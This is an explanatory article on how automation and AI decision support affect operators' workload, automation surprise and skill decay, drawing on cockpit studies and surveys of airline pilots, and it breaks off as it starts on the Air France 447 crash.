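# How AI decision support affects operators' workload, automation surprise and skills

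## Workload, automation surprise and skill decay: what they are and how they are measured

Decision support is equipment or software that filters information, gives a diagnosis or recommends an action, but leaves the decision to a person. Examples include a cockpit display that warns of another aircraft, a program that marks a suspicious spot on a scan, and a language model that proposes a repair for faulty code. The operator is the person responsible for the task, such as a pilot, plant controller, driver, doctor or engineer. Automation is a broader term that also includes machines that carry out the action.

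Organisations buy these systems to make work faster, safer or less tiring. Since at least the early 1970s, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have studied whether automation makes the operator's own job easier. A machine that performs well can still leave its operator busy at the wrong moments, unsure what it is doing, or out of practice. Most of the vocabulary for these problems comes from aviation and process control, and medical researchers who study AI have adopted much of it.

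### What a machine can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages that a machine can support: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, when a nurse manages the blood sugar of a hospital patient with diabetes, a sensor under the skin measures the patient's glucose every few minutes. Software works out the trend and predicts that glucose will fall dangerously low within half an hour. The program then recommends a smaller dose of insulin, and a pump changes the dose.

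A hospital can automate any of these stages and leave the others to the nurse. It can also automate a stage partly, so that the program lists several doses, proposes one, or changes the dose unless the nurse objects. The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does, and it rises as the machine moves from gathering information towards choosing and carrying out actions. Decision support leaves carrying out the action to the nurse. Once the pump changes the dose without the nurse's approval, the nurse becomes a supervisor, a job with different demands. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore proposed that designers judge each choice by its effects on people's mental workload, awareness of the situation, skill, and complacency, which is the habit of watching a reliable machine too little. Researchers have since tested, in nuclear control rooms and elsewhere, whether a higher degree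 of automation makes its failures harder to handle.

### Mental workload and how to measure it

Mental workload is the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task takes up. It differs from task load, the amount of work there is to do. A learner and an experienced driver on the same roundabout have the same task load, but the learner has far less attention to spare. Researchers have never agreed on one exact definition of workload, and *Human Mental Workload* (Longo, Wickens and colleagues, 2022) lists 68. One useful definition, from *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988), is the burden on the operator of reaching a particular level of performance. By that definition, a new system can make the work much harder or much easier without changing the results.

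Hart and Staveland's questionnaire, the NASA-TLX, is the standard way to measure workload. The operator rates the task on six scales, either after it or during it. The table gives invented ratings for someone who spent a night watching an alarm panel on which almost nothing happened.

| Scale | What the operator rates | Rating (1–20) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking and perceiving the task required | 14 | 4 |
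| Physical demand | How much bodily activity it required | 2 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How hurried the pace was | 4 | 1 |
| Performance | Success at the task, from perfect (1) to failure (20) | 6 | 2 |
| Effort | How hard the operator had to work to perform that well | 12 | 3 |
| Frustration | How insecure, discouraged or irritated the operator felt | 16 | 5 |

The operator sets the weights in a separate step, by picking from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales the one that has more to do with his or her own understanding of workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picked it. Multiplying each rating by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 15 gives an overall score of 12.5.

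Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average, which they call Raw TLX. Here that gives 9, so readers comparing scores need to know which version produced them. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and found 29 that compared the two. Some found the raw version more sensitive to changes in the task, some less, and some the same. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) argues that the full version is worth using because it gives more insight for a reasonable amount of participants' time. Neither version has an agreed "redline", a score above which workload is too high. A score of 12 means little alone, but it is informative when compared with the same people's score on the same task without the machine.

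Ratings depend on what people notice and remember. Measuring performance on a second task avoids this problem. For example, the operator presses a button whenever a tone sounds while doing the main job, and slow or missed presses suggest that the main job leaves little attention to spare. The choice of second task matters because, according to a theory by Wickens that Longo and colleagues describe, seeing and hearing draw on partly separate resources. An operator may therefore respond to tones promptly even when a crowded screen takes up all their visual attention. The second task can also interfere with the main one.

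Eye and heart measures don't require the operator to answer questions. Pupils tend to widen and the heart tends to beat faster as mental effort rises, and sensors can track both from moment to moment. But both also respond to many things besides mental effort. *Measuring mental workload in assistive wearable devices* cites a study in which participants' heart rates rose because they were squatting. *Measurement of Mental Workload in Clinical Medicine* describes a medical simulation in which a participant's heart rate was high during the normal phase, presumably because the participant expected trouble, and fell once the trouble came.

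Workload measures can disagree, often without any of them being faulty, because they measure different things. Performance measures capture the result, ratings capture how much effort it seemed to take, a second task shows how much attention is left over, and physiological measures track arousal, whatever its cause. An operator can keep performance steady by working much harder, which raises only the ratings. A novice may report low workload because he or she has not yet seen what is difficult. *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* describes an experiment with the video game Pong in which scores fell steadily as the game got harder. Pupil size, reported effort and enjoyment rose up to a middle level of difficulty and then fell, most likely because the players stopped trying. Narrow pupils may therefore mean either that a task is easy or that the person has given up on a hard one.

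Researchers usually recommend combining several measures, but many use only one. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, a 2025 review of 46 studies of people working beside robots, found that more than half used the NASA-TLX questionnaire, five used eye tracking and one measured heart-rate variability. Much of the evidence on workload therefore comes from people's own ratings of how loaded they felt.

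Low workload can be a hazard for an operator who must react to rare events. One explanation, malleable attentional resource theory, holds that attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little, so the operator has less attention available when a problem suddenly arises. A second line of research suggests that "underload" is partly a misnomer. People who watch for rare signals often rate their workload as extremely high, because staying alert through boredom is hard work. Hart counts this among the cases where ratings differ from apparent demands. The invented night shift in the table shows this pattern, with almost nothing to do and high scores for effort and frustration. The first account points to giving operators more to do, and the second to shortening their watches. On both accounts, taking tasks away from operators does not necessarily leave them rested and attentive.

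### Losing track, relying too much, losing the skill

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces the definition to a 1995 paper by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley. For example, a ship's officer with full awareness sees a dot on the radar, recognises it as a ferry on a crossing course and foresees that the two ships will meet in eight minutes. Seeing the dot is only the first step. An operator who has lost this awareness because a machine has been running the process is "out of the loop". In the studies that Hart surveyed, awareness and workload were sometimes positively correlated, sometimes negatively and sometimes not at all, so awareness is not simply the reverse of workload.

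An automation surprise occurs when an operator notices that the system is not doing what he or she expected. This can happen when the operator loses track of the system's mode, the setting that determines how it behaves and what a given input does. On a drug pump, typing "10" might mean ten millilitres an hour in one mode and ten milligrams an hour in another. A nurse who has the wrong mode in mind will enter the number, see nothing odd, and later find that the bag is emptying too fast. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on cockpit studies to explain that surprises are most likely when the machine acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's understanding of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Pilots mostly discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, seldom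 from the displays, and by then there may be little time to recover.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. It is nearly the opposite of automation surprise, because the operator is not surprised when they should be. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers both omission errors, where the operator misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, where the operator follows wrong advice.

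*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The comparison is strong because every reader saw both kinds of suggestion. But the AI was simulated and the experimenters set its error rate, so the figures describe how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI and do not predict mistakes in a clinic.

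Skill decay, which medical papers usually call deskilling, is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A pharmacist who has let software calculate doses for years may be slow and unsure when working out a child's dose on paper. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that describes deskilling as a long-term risk, because AI gradually reduces the opportunities to practise diagnostic reasoning. Single-session experiments can hardly detect such a gradual effect. A proper test follows the same people over months or years, or compares people who differ only in how much they have practised.

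A quicker test measures return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do a task by hand after the automation that was doing it stops. Poor results are easy to misread, since an operator may do badly because the skill has faded over months or because they have been out of the loop for ten minutes and do not know the state of the process. Practice helps with faded skill but does little for lost awareness of the process, which calls for better displays or more time to take over. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can have the operator work by hand from the start and see whether the weakness remains.

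### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) brought these problems together in *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants but includes examples from flight decks. She starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

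Taking over from automation requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and sends the output swinging around the target. The sense of when and how strongly to act fades without use, so experts who have only been watching may end up controlling the plant like beginners. They also cannot easily tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from their own clumsy corrections, and each further correction adds to their workload. This happens when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs an operator who is more skilled and less burdened than usual.

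Bainbridge distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that operators need for diagnosis. The first is long-term knowledge of how the process behaves. People develop it by using it and seeing the results, and they retrieve it well only if they retrieve it often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have those skills. The second is knowledge of the plant's present state. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who must act on an alarm at once has no time to do this.

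The operator's remaining task is to monitor the system, but Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, and someone must notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the plant installed it to decide faster, and on more factors, than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the computer was meant to improve on. Bainbridge's last irony is therefore that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may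 need the most spending on training.

The paper draws on other people's studies, which support some parts of its argument better than others. The vigilance limit rested on experiments, while the worry about the next generation of operators was a forecast. The workload studies it cites had mixed results. In one reported by Ephrath, a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Ephrath and Young found manual control better for a single control loop and an autopilot better in a busy cockpit simulator. In research by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots on autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, apparently because they no longer had to steer. The paper's argument is compatible with automation lightening most of the working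 day, and with automation making a plant safer overall if failures become rare enough to outweigh the poorer handling of each one.

Based on this diagnosis, she recommends some hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. She also recommends that computers make decisions by methods and at a pace the operator can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, go further, arguing that the human variability designers try to remove is what fills the gaps in their designs. The original problem also arises with AI. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, discuss what Endsley calls the automation conundrum: the more reliable a system becomes, the less its overseer attends to it, and the less able that person is to step in.

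### What checking costs

Ephrath's operators had to spend time and effort deciding whether the machine's output was right. Some invented figures show how this checking reduces the time that AI saves. Suppose a task takes 10 minutes unaided. With AI, setting up the request takes 2 minutes and checking the result takes 3. A wrong output takes another 15 minutes to repair, longer than doing the task by hand, because the operator must find out what went wrong and undo it. If 20 per cent of outputs are wrong, the average time is 2 + 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 8 minutes, which saves 2 minutes. If 40 per cent are wrong, the average is 11 minutes, one minute longer than working unaided.

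In general, let *T* be the unaided time, *s* the set-up time, *c* the checking time, *r* the repair time and *p* the share of outputs that are wrong. Then:

average time with AI = *s* + *c* + *p* × *r*

AI saves time only if *p* < (*T* − *s* − *c*) / *r*

Here the break-even point is 5/15, or one wrong output in three. If the operator could throw a bad output away and start again by hand, *r* would be 10 and the AI could be wrong half the time before it took more time than it saved. If checking took 8 minutes, the AI would save no time even if it were never wrong, because set-up and checking alone would take the full 10 minutes.

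The formula assumes that the check catches every error. If it catches only half, and 20 per cent of outputs are wrong, the average drops to 6.5 minutes because the operator repairs only half of the bad outputs, and one task in ten goes out wrong. An operator who stops checking needs 2 minutes a task and passes on every error. Time saved will therefore look greatest where people check least, which is a reason to measure errors as well. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that users defer to an AI more readily as its output becomes harder to verify.

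Explaining the AI's reasoning is a natural remedy, but results so far are mixed. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 works. In one study, written explanations added to people's mental load and did not stop them from following wrong advice. Overlays that marked the relevant part of a medical image did better, improving precision without raising workload.

The average also doesn't show how the work is spread over time. At 20 per cent wrong, the average in the example is 8 minutes, but four out of five tasks take 5 minutes and the other takes 20. A tool that needed 8 minutes for every task would have the same average and a much lower peak. If a new task comes in every 10 minutes, an unaided operator is always busy but never behind. With the AI, the operator is idle half the time until a bad output comes, and then falls 10 minutes behind. Two bad outputs in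 a row put the operator 20 minutes behind, and it takes four good ones to catch up. If errors occurred at random, both tasks in any given pair would go wrong 4 per cent of the time.

Machine errors tend to coincide with heavy workload, because unusual situations often produce more tasks, harder tasks and worse machine output at once. Woods and Sarter call the general pattern the escalation principle: the more trouble there is in a process, the more information people must handle to deal with it, and any extra work of dealing with the machine tends to come at the same time. They use Earl Wiener's term "clumsy automation" for systems that add work at these busy times. Designers can instead have the computer help when workload peaks, as in an experiment by Chu and Rouse, described by Bainbridge, in which the computer took over decisions only once a queue of tasks had built up. However, operators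 do not always accept help at such times. Sinaiko observed in 1972 that people let the computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

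## Airline pilots and the flight management computer: how automation surprises arise

Much of the research on automation surprise has studied airliners whose computers can fly nearly the whole route. Pilots call the flight deck of such an aircraft a "glass cockpit" because screens have replaced most of the dials. Its central system is the flight management computer, which stores the planned route, calculates speeds and heights for it, and flies the aircraft along it through the autopilot and the autothrottle (the device that moves the engine levers). Pilots still decide where the aircraft goes, but for most of the flight they do so by instructing the computer and checking that it does what they intended.

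### What the modes do

A pilot can give these instructions in two places, which Sarter and Woods (1993) describe for the Boeing 737-300 in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. The first is a keyboard with a small screen, where the pilot types in a whole route with its speed and height limits. This works well on long stretches where plans seldom change. The second is a panel of knobs and buttons, where the pilot dials in a single heading, speed or altitude and the autopilot flies to it. Pilots use the panel when a controller wants an immediate change.

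The active mode determines which instructions the autopilot follows, and how. These are the main modes for climbing and descending, though their names vary between aircraft:

| Mode | What the pilot sets | What the aircraft does |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed | A rate, such as 1,500 feet a minute | Climbs or descends at that rate |
| Level change | A target altitude and a speed | Sets the engines to climb power or near idle and holds the speed with the nose angle, so the rate varies |
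| Altitude capture | Nothing: it starts by itself near the target altitude | Eases out of the climb or descent and levels off |
| Vertical navigation | A whole profile, typed in beforehand | Follows the calculated heights and speeds |

A mode can change because the pilot presses a button, the aircraft reaches a target, or the system intervenes to keep the aircraft safe. For example, if a 737 pilot in vertical speed mode selects too steep a climb, the aircraft slows down and the autopilot switches to level change mode to protect the airspeed. The rate of climb may then change sharply without further pilot input. The short mode labels on the display in front of each pilot change to show the new mode.

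No single mode is hard to understand, but the pilot has to know what each one does, which one is active and what would make that change. There are also more modes than the table lists. Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways for a pilot to change altitude.

### One surprise, step by step

*Palmer's Kill the Capture Event* sets out a case that the NASA researcher Everett Palmer reported from a simulator study with airline crews.

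1. An MD-80 airliner is climbing towards its assigned altitude in a mode that holds airspeed. The autopilot has the altitude as its target and will level off there.
2. The pilot wants to level off less abruptly, and looks at the altimeter, the rate of climb and the mode labels.
3. The pilot reaches for the wheel that sets vertical speed, in order to slow the climb.
4. While the pilot's hand is moving, the aircraft comes close enough to its target for the autopilot to switch by itself to altitude capture.
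5. The pilot turns the wheel. A moment earlier this would have slowed the climb and left the target in place. Now it cancels the capture and clears the target altitude.
6. The aircraft climbs through the assigned altitude and keeps going.

The pilot looked at the right instruments and began to make an input that was correct at that moment but no longer correct when completed. In Palmer's case, the aircraft passed its target of 5,000 feet while climbing at about 4,000 feet a minute. The captain noticed the problem from the altitude and stopped the climb at about 5,500 feet, but wrongly thought that the levelling-off had never been armed. Rushby, a computer scientist who analysed this kind of autopilot, points out that vertical speed mode seems straightforward until one allows for a capture mode that starts automatically.

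A mode change that no pilot commanded also played a part in an incident on the evening of 24 July 2011, when a Thai Airways Boeing 777 was approaching Melbourne. Australia's transport safety investigators, ATSB (2013), examined the incident, which ended without a crash. According to their findings, listed in AeroInside's *Thai B773 at Melbourne on Jul 24th 2011* (2013), the vertical navigation system changed automatically from speed mode, in which the nose angle holds a target speed, to path mode, in which it holds a calculated path. The captain probably experienced an "automation surprise", and the crew did not manage the descent as the approach procedure required. The tower controller saw that the aircraft was too low and asked the crew to check their altitude. ATSB's *The need for constant vigilance, even with automatic systems* adds that the captain may not have fully understood some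 aspects of the automation.

### Wiener's surveys and clumsy automation

Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, was among the first to ask airline pilots about automation surprises. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) describes a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. Among those with more than a year on the 757, about 55 per cent agreed that things still happened that surprised them, and about 20 per cent agreed that there were modes and features they still did not understand.

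The difference between physical and mental work explains the mixed feelings about workload. Wiener observes in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the new cockpits require less physical, visible work but a great deal of planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives. The equipment was reliable and efficient, but it also made new and more serious errors possible.

Wiener's phrase "clumsy automation" describes automation that saves work when the crew has time to spare and adds work when they are busy. In cruise, when the pilots have little to do, the computer steers and calculates fuel. If a controller assigns a different runway near the airport, one pilot must look down and type in the new approach while the crew is also talking to controllers, slowing down and running checklists. In some aircraft the computer then deletes all the height limits entered for the old approach,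 because they may no longer apply. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, cites research in which pilots often did not check for this deletion and so did not notice it.

Pilots gave Sarter and Woods 54 reports of problems with data entry, many of them about the computer rejecting what the pilot had typed. The airline was running three slightly different versions of the software, each with its own format for certain entries, and the message "Invalid Entry" did not help pilots find the right format. These problems often arose under time pressure, and in some cases they contributed to the aircraft breaking an altitude limit.

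This evidence consists of opinions and incidents. It shows that pilots encounter clumsy automation, but not how much work the computer adds or saves in each phase of flight. Measuring that would require comparing workload with and without the computer. The opinions also need some care, because *A Longitudinal Study of Automation Skill Acquisition in the Airbus A320 Aircraft*, which partly repeated Wiener's survey at American Airlines, found that attitudes to automation were stable over time and depended only slightly on hands-on experience. They seemed to come more from a network of shared beliefs than from particular events. Even so, Wiener (1990) expected the cockpit findings to apply equally to nuclear power, medicine and manufacturing.

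### What Sarter and Woods found

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, wanted to know what lay behind answers like those Wiener had collected. In a study published in 1992, they put his two statements to 737-300 pilots at one airline and asked them to describe actual surprises in detail. Of 887 pilots, 135 (15 per cent) replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 per cent that there were modes they did not understand. Of the 104 who had never flown a glass cockpit before, 54 per cent reported not understanding some modes, compared with 11 per cent of the 19 who had. The descriptions are more useful than the percentages, which are a poor guide to all pilots because so few replied, and perhaps mainly those with a surprise to report.

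Vertical navigation caused the most trouble. Pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not tell what it would do next. One crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level at the point where the descent should have begun. By the time the crew had worked out why, the aircraft was past that point and its speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the calculated path, which triggered an air traffic control alert and took the aircraft to its maximum speed. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded, most often from vertical speed to level change.

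Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews during 15 training sessions for the 737-300. After the first three sessions, the pilots rarely had difficulty with basic operations. Their later mistakes and questions concerned how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does in a normal take-off but be unable to use that knowledge when asked about an abandoned one. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. The training may have encouraged it by mostly teaching "recipes" for particular tasks.

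Pilots can report only the problems they have noticed, so a third study, published in 1994, created problems on purpose. Twenty pilots each made an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in airline service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what each pilot did and asked questions at quiet moments.

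Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty with the routine tasks. The unusual ones went much worse:

- **Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots.** Below 64 knots the autothrottle pushes the engine levers forward to take-off power. A pilot who pulls them back without disconnecting it will find them moving forward again. Sixteen of the 20 left out the disconnection when they described what they would do. Of the four who included it, one believed it was standard procedure and did not know the reason.
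- **Leaving the automatic approach mode.** A pilot may have to do this at once to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots could name all three ways of doing it and seven could name none. Another seven mixed methods that work with methods that do not.
- **Losing the glideslope**, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. When the observer made the signal fail, its indicator vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at that display.

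Some pilots were surprised to find these gaps. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots overestimate their understanding because they can get through ordinary flights with a few familiar methods and seldom need the parts of the system they do not know. If pilots do overestimate their understanding, Wiener's surveys understate the problem.

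Experience helped: five of the six trainees forgot at least once to switch on a mode that would fly to the new targets they had entered, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. The experienced pilots were also better at avoiding clumsy automation. To join a new course at low altitude, 13 of them used the simple panel and one programmed the computer, while five of the six trainees chose the computer. At 29,000 feet, where they had time to type, most of the experienced pilots programmed the descent. They used less automation when they were busy, much as the people in Sinaiko's study had overridden the computer under heavy load.

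The simulator study shows that trained pilots can lack knowledge they would need in an emergency. It does not show how often this matters in service, because Sarter and Woods chose the events to expose weaknesses, and for several they asked pilots what they would do instead of simulating the event. They also tested only one aircraft type, so they went on to study the Airbus A320, which has more powerful automation. In 1997 they published surprises collected from A320 pilots. *Team play with a powerful and independent agent* (Sarter and Woods, 2000) followed with a full simulation, in which mode errors and surprises still occurred. Pilots also seemed to have more chances to intervene too late or not at all, possibly because the A320's systems did more on their own and affected one another more.

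### Why the three conditions work together

From the cockpit studies, Woods and Sarter linked surprises to three conditions: the automation acts without a new command, the user's mental model has gaps, and feedback is weak. Palmer's case has all three. The autopilot switched to capture mode on its own, the pilot did not allow for what the wheel does in that mode, and only a small label showed that the mode had changed.

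Each condition makes the others worse. When a system acts only on command, an operator who misunderstands it sees the error right after the input and can connect the two. A flight management computer, however, may act on an entry made hours earlier. The pilot then needs a good mental model to see the connection, but weak feedback makes that model hard to build because the pilot sees what the aircraft did and not why. Pilots can therefore fly for years without correcting a mistaken idea. The information they need is usually somewhere in the cockpit. In the missed descent, the crew could have found the old cruise altitude by calling up the right page, but they would first have had to suspect that it was the cause.

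Woods and Sarter identified the three conditions as a pattern across many incidents. Their studies did not vary the conditions one at a time, so they do not establish how much each contributes or whether a surprise needs all three. Woods and Sarter treat a surprise as a breakdown in coordination between crew and machine, and they reject both "human error" and "over-automation" as explanations. Training managers also told them that the systems took more time to learn than the airlines had for teaching.

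### Complacency or sensemaking?

Researchers still disagree about what happens in the pilot's mind. Parasuraman and Manzey argue in a 2010 review that an operator who works with a reliable system for a long time without seeing it fail comes to trust it too much. The operator then gives it less attention, or looks at the display without taking in the information, and loses track of the situation. Each uneventful flight strengthens this habit, which they compare to "learned carelessness". Because the habit depends on having seen no failures, even one clear failure may reduce trust considerably. They see a need to make operators more resistant to complacency and automation bias.

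Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) explain surprise with a sensemaking model. In their account, a pilot always interprets the instruments through a "frame", a working idea of what the aircraft is doing and will do next. The frame determines which signs the pilot looks for and what they seem to mean, so small mismatches are easy to explain away. The pilot is surprised when the mismatch grows too large for the frame, and then has to adjust it or, in a harder case, search for a new one while still flying the aircraft. The model doesn't assume that the pilot was careless, and it implies that pilots should train with ambiguous and conflicting information.

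The two accounts explain the missed descent differently. On the complacency account, the crew had stopped checking because the computer normally starts the descent correctly. On the sensemaking account, they may have checked and seen nothing wrong, because everything on the screens agreed with their belief that the descent was properly programmed. An incident report would look much the same in either case.

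### The Dutch pilot survey

De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots to estimate how often surprises occur in ordinary flying. The survey is one of the few tests of the two models outside the laboratory. They recruited the pilots through the Dutch pilots' union, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings. The median pilot was 38 years old and had flown 7,500 hours. They asked the pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" and to answer questions about that event.

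Pilots experienced about three surprises a year each. The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so that is roughly one surprise every 110 flights. In about a tenth of cases, the aircraft ended up in an undesired state, such as the wrong height or speed, and only one pilot reported damage. An airline with 1,000 such pilots would have about 3,000 surprises a year, and about 300 of them would leave an aircraft in an undesired state. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and in duty periods of over eight hours.

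De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used three of the survey topics to compare the models. For each topic, they worked out what the models imply and looked at the answers for the 180 surprises that pilots had described.

| Topic | Complacency model | Sensemaking model | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust in the system fall? | Yes, perhaps considerably | Not necessarily | 59% no change; 9% a large fall |
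| Who or what revealed the problem? | An alarm or the other pilot | The pilot, without outside help | 89% the pilot; 7% an alarm; 5% the other pilot |
| What was the cause? | Too much trust, lost awareness | Lack of knowledge of the system | 63% system malfunction; 24% wrong input; 19% lack of knowledge; 12% too much trust; 8% lost awareness |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that all three results support sensemaking. They do have a case, but each result is weaker than it looks.

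Parasuraman and Manzey say that a single failure *may* reduce trust considerably, so their model allows for many surprises without a large loss of trust. These pilots had also flown for years and met several surprises a year, so they would learn little from one more. And 41 per cent did report some loss of trust, though it was usually small.

A more basic problem with asking who noticed a surprise is that the survey covered only events pilots had noticed, since it asked about moments when they had exclaimed in surprise. It could not capture mode changes that pilots missed through inattention, which are exactly the events the complacency model is about. Such events probably do occur, since pilots told Sarter and Woods that uncommanded mode changes were hard to track on the cockpit displays. A missed change may do no harm if the aircraft keeps doing roughly what the pilot wants, and the three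 surprises a year are the cases where it visibly did something else. It is also unclear why the complacency model should require an alarm or a colleague to alert the pilot, since an aircraft's failure to descend is a strong sign of a problem that even an inattentive pilot can see.

De Boer and Dekker's findings about causes depend on how they classified the most common answer. In 63 per cent of cases, the pilot blamed a system malfunction. They count this as a lack of understanding, reasoning that certified aircraft systems rarely fail and that pilots probably call a system faulty when it does something they did not expect. That is plausible, but they did not check it against maintenance records or detailed accounts of the events, and they say further research is needed to confirm it. If it is wrong, the largest group of answers supports neither model.

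Without that group, the comparison is between "lack of knowledge" at 19 per cent and "too much trust" at 12 per cent, but these percentages appear to have different bases. Pilots could tick several causes, and they gave 315 reasons for the 180 surprises. The 38 mentions of too much trust are 12 per cent of the reasons but 21 per cent of the surprises. The 63 per cent for malfunction must be a share of surprises, because 63 per cent of 315 is 198, which is more than the number of surprises. The 19 per cent for lack of knowledge is much more likely to be a share of surprises too. If it and the 24 per cent for wrong input were shares of reasons, the five causes in the table would add up to at least 310 of the 315 reasons, leaving almost none for the other four causes on the form and the space for "other". As a share of surprises, 19 per cent means that about 34 pilots mentioned a lack of knowledge,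 slightly fewer than the 38 who mentioned too much trust.

A separate question, about surprises in general, supports De Boer and Dekker a little better. On a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very often), pilots gave lack of knowledge an average of 3.1 and too much trust 2.9. But pilots may find it easier to admit to a lack of knowledge than to complacency. The significance tests for trust and discovery don't help to choose between the two models either, because they compare the answers with an even spread over all the options, which neither model predicts.

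The factors that De Boer and Hurts linked to surprises are better evidence for the sensemaking model. Experienced pilots had fewer surprises, although they should have had more if trouble-free experience breeds complacency. Complex modes produced more surprises, as one would expect if the difficulty were understanding. The effect of long duty periods fits an attention-based explanation at least as well, since tired pilots monitor less. One pilot's account fits neither model neatly. After the crew programmed a new approach, the aircraft began to turn back towards the start of it, and the pilot was briefly surprised despite knowing why.

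### Remedies for different surprises

The two models may describe different surprises, or different parts of the same one. Olson cites research showing that pilots in highly automated cockpits no longer scan all their instruments. They check particular indications to confirm the changes they expect, so they tend to miss unexpected ones. On this view, pilots' understanding of the automation directs their attention, and gaps in that understanding cause gaps in monitoring that look like complacency to an observer. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, distinguishes surprises caused by a poor mental model from those caused by poor information about what the automation is doing, and argues that no single remedy can address both.

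The cockpit cases support this. Better teaching would help the pilots who did not know that the autothrottle would push the levers forward again. It would help less for those who missed the glideslope failure, because the display signalled the failure only by removing something. A warning that appears would be easier to see. In Palmer's case, the pilot had checked the mode labels just before acting, so advice to monitor more carefully would have helped little. A wheel that could not cancel the target altitude would have prevented the overshoot.

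Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, describes an accident that the crew could not have prepared for, because no training, written guidance or documentation covered what the automation did. A joint working group of US regulators and industry, whose report the FAA published in 2013, similarly found that training had not eliminated flight management errors and that systems this complex also needed other remedies, though it thought training could improve.

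## Air France 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes: surprise and overload together

Most automation surprises on airliners do no harm. In three crashes that killed 574 people between 2009 and 2019, the surprise came with so much else to do that the crews never regained control. They had to fly by hand, deal with several alarms and work out why the aircraft was behaving strangely, and each task took attention from the others.

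### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit, one flying and one monitoring. As the aircraft passed through the top of a cloud layer, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings no longer matched. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, published its final report in July 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the seabed.

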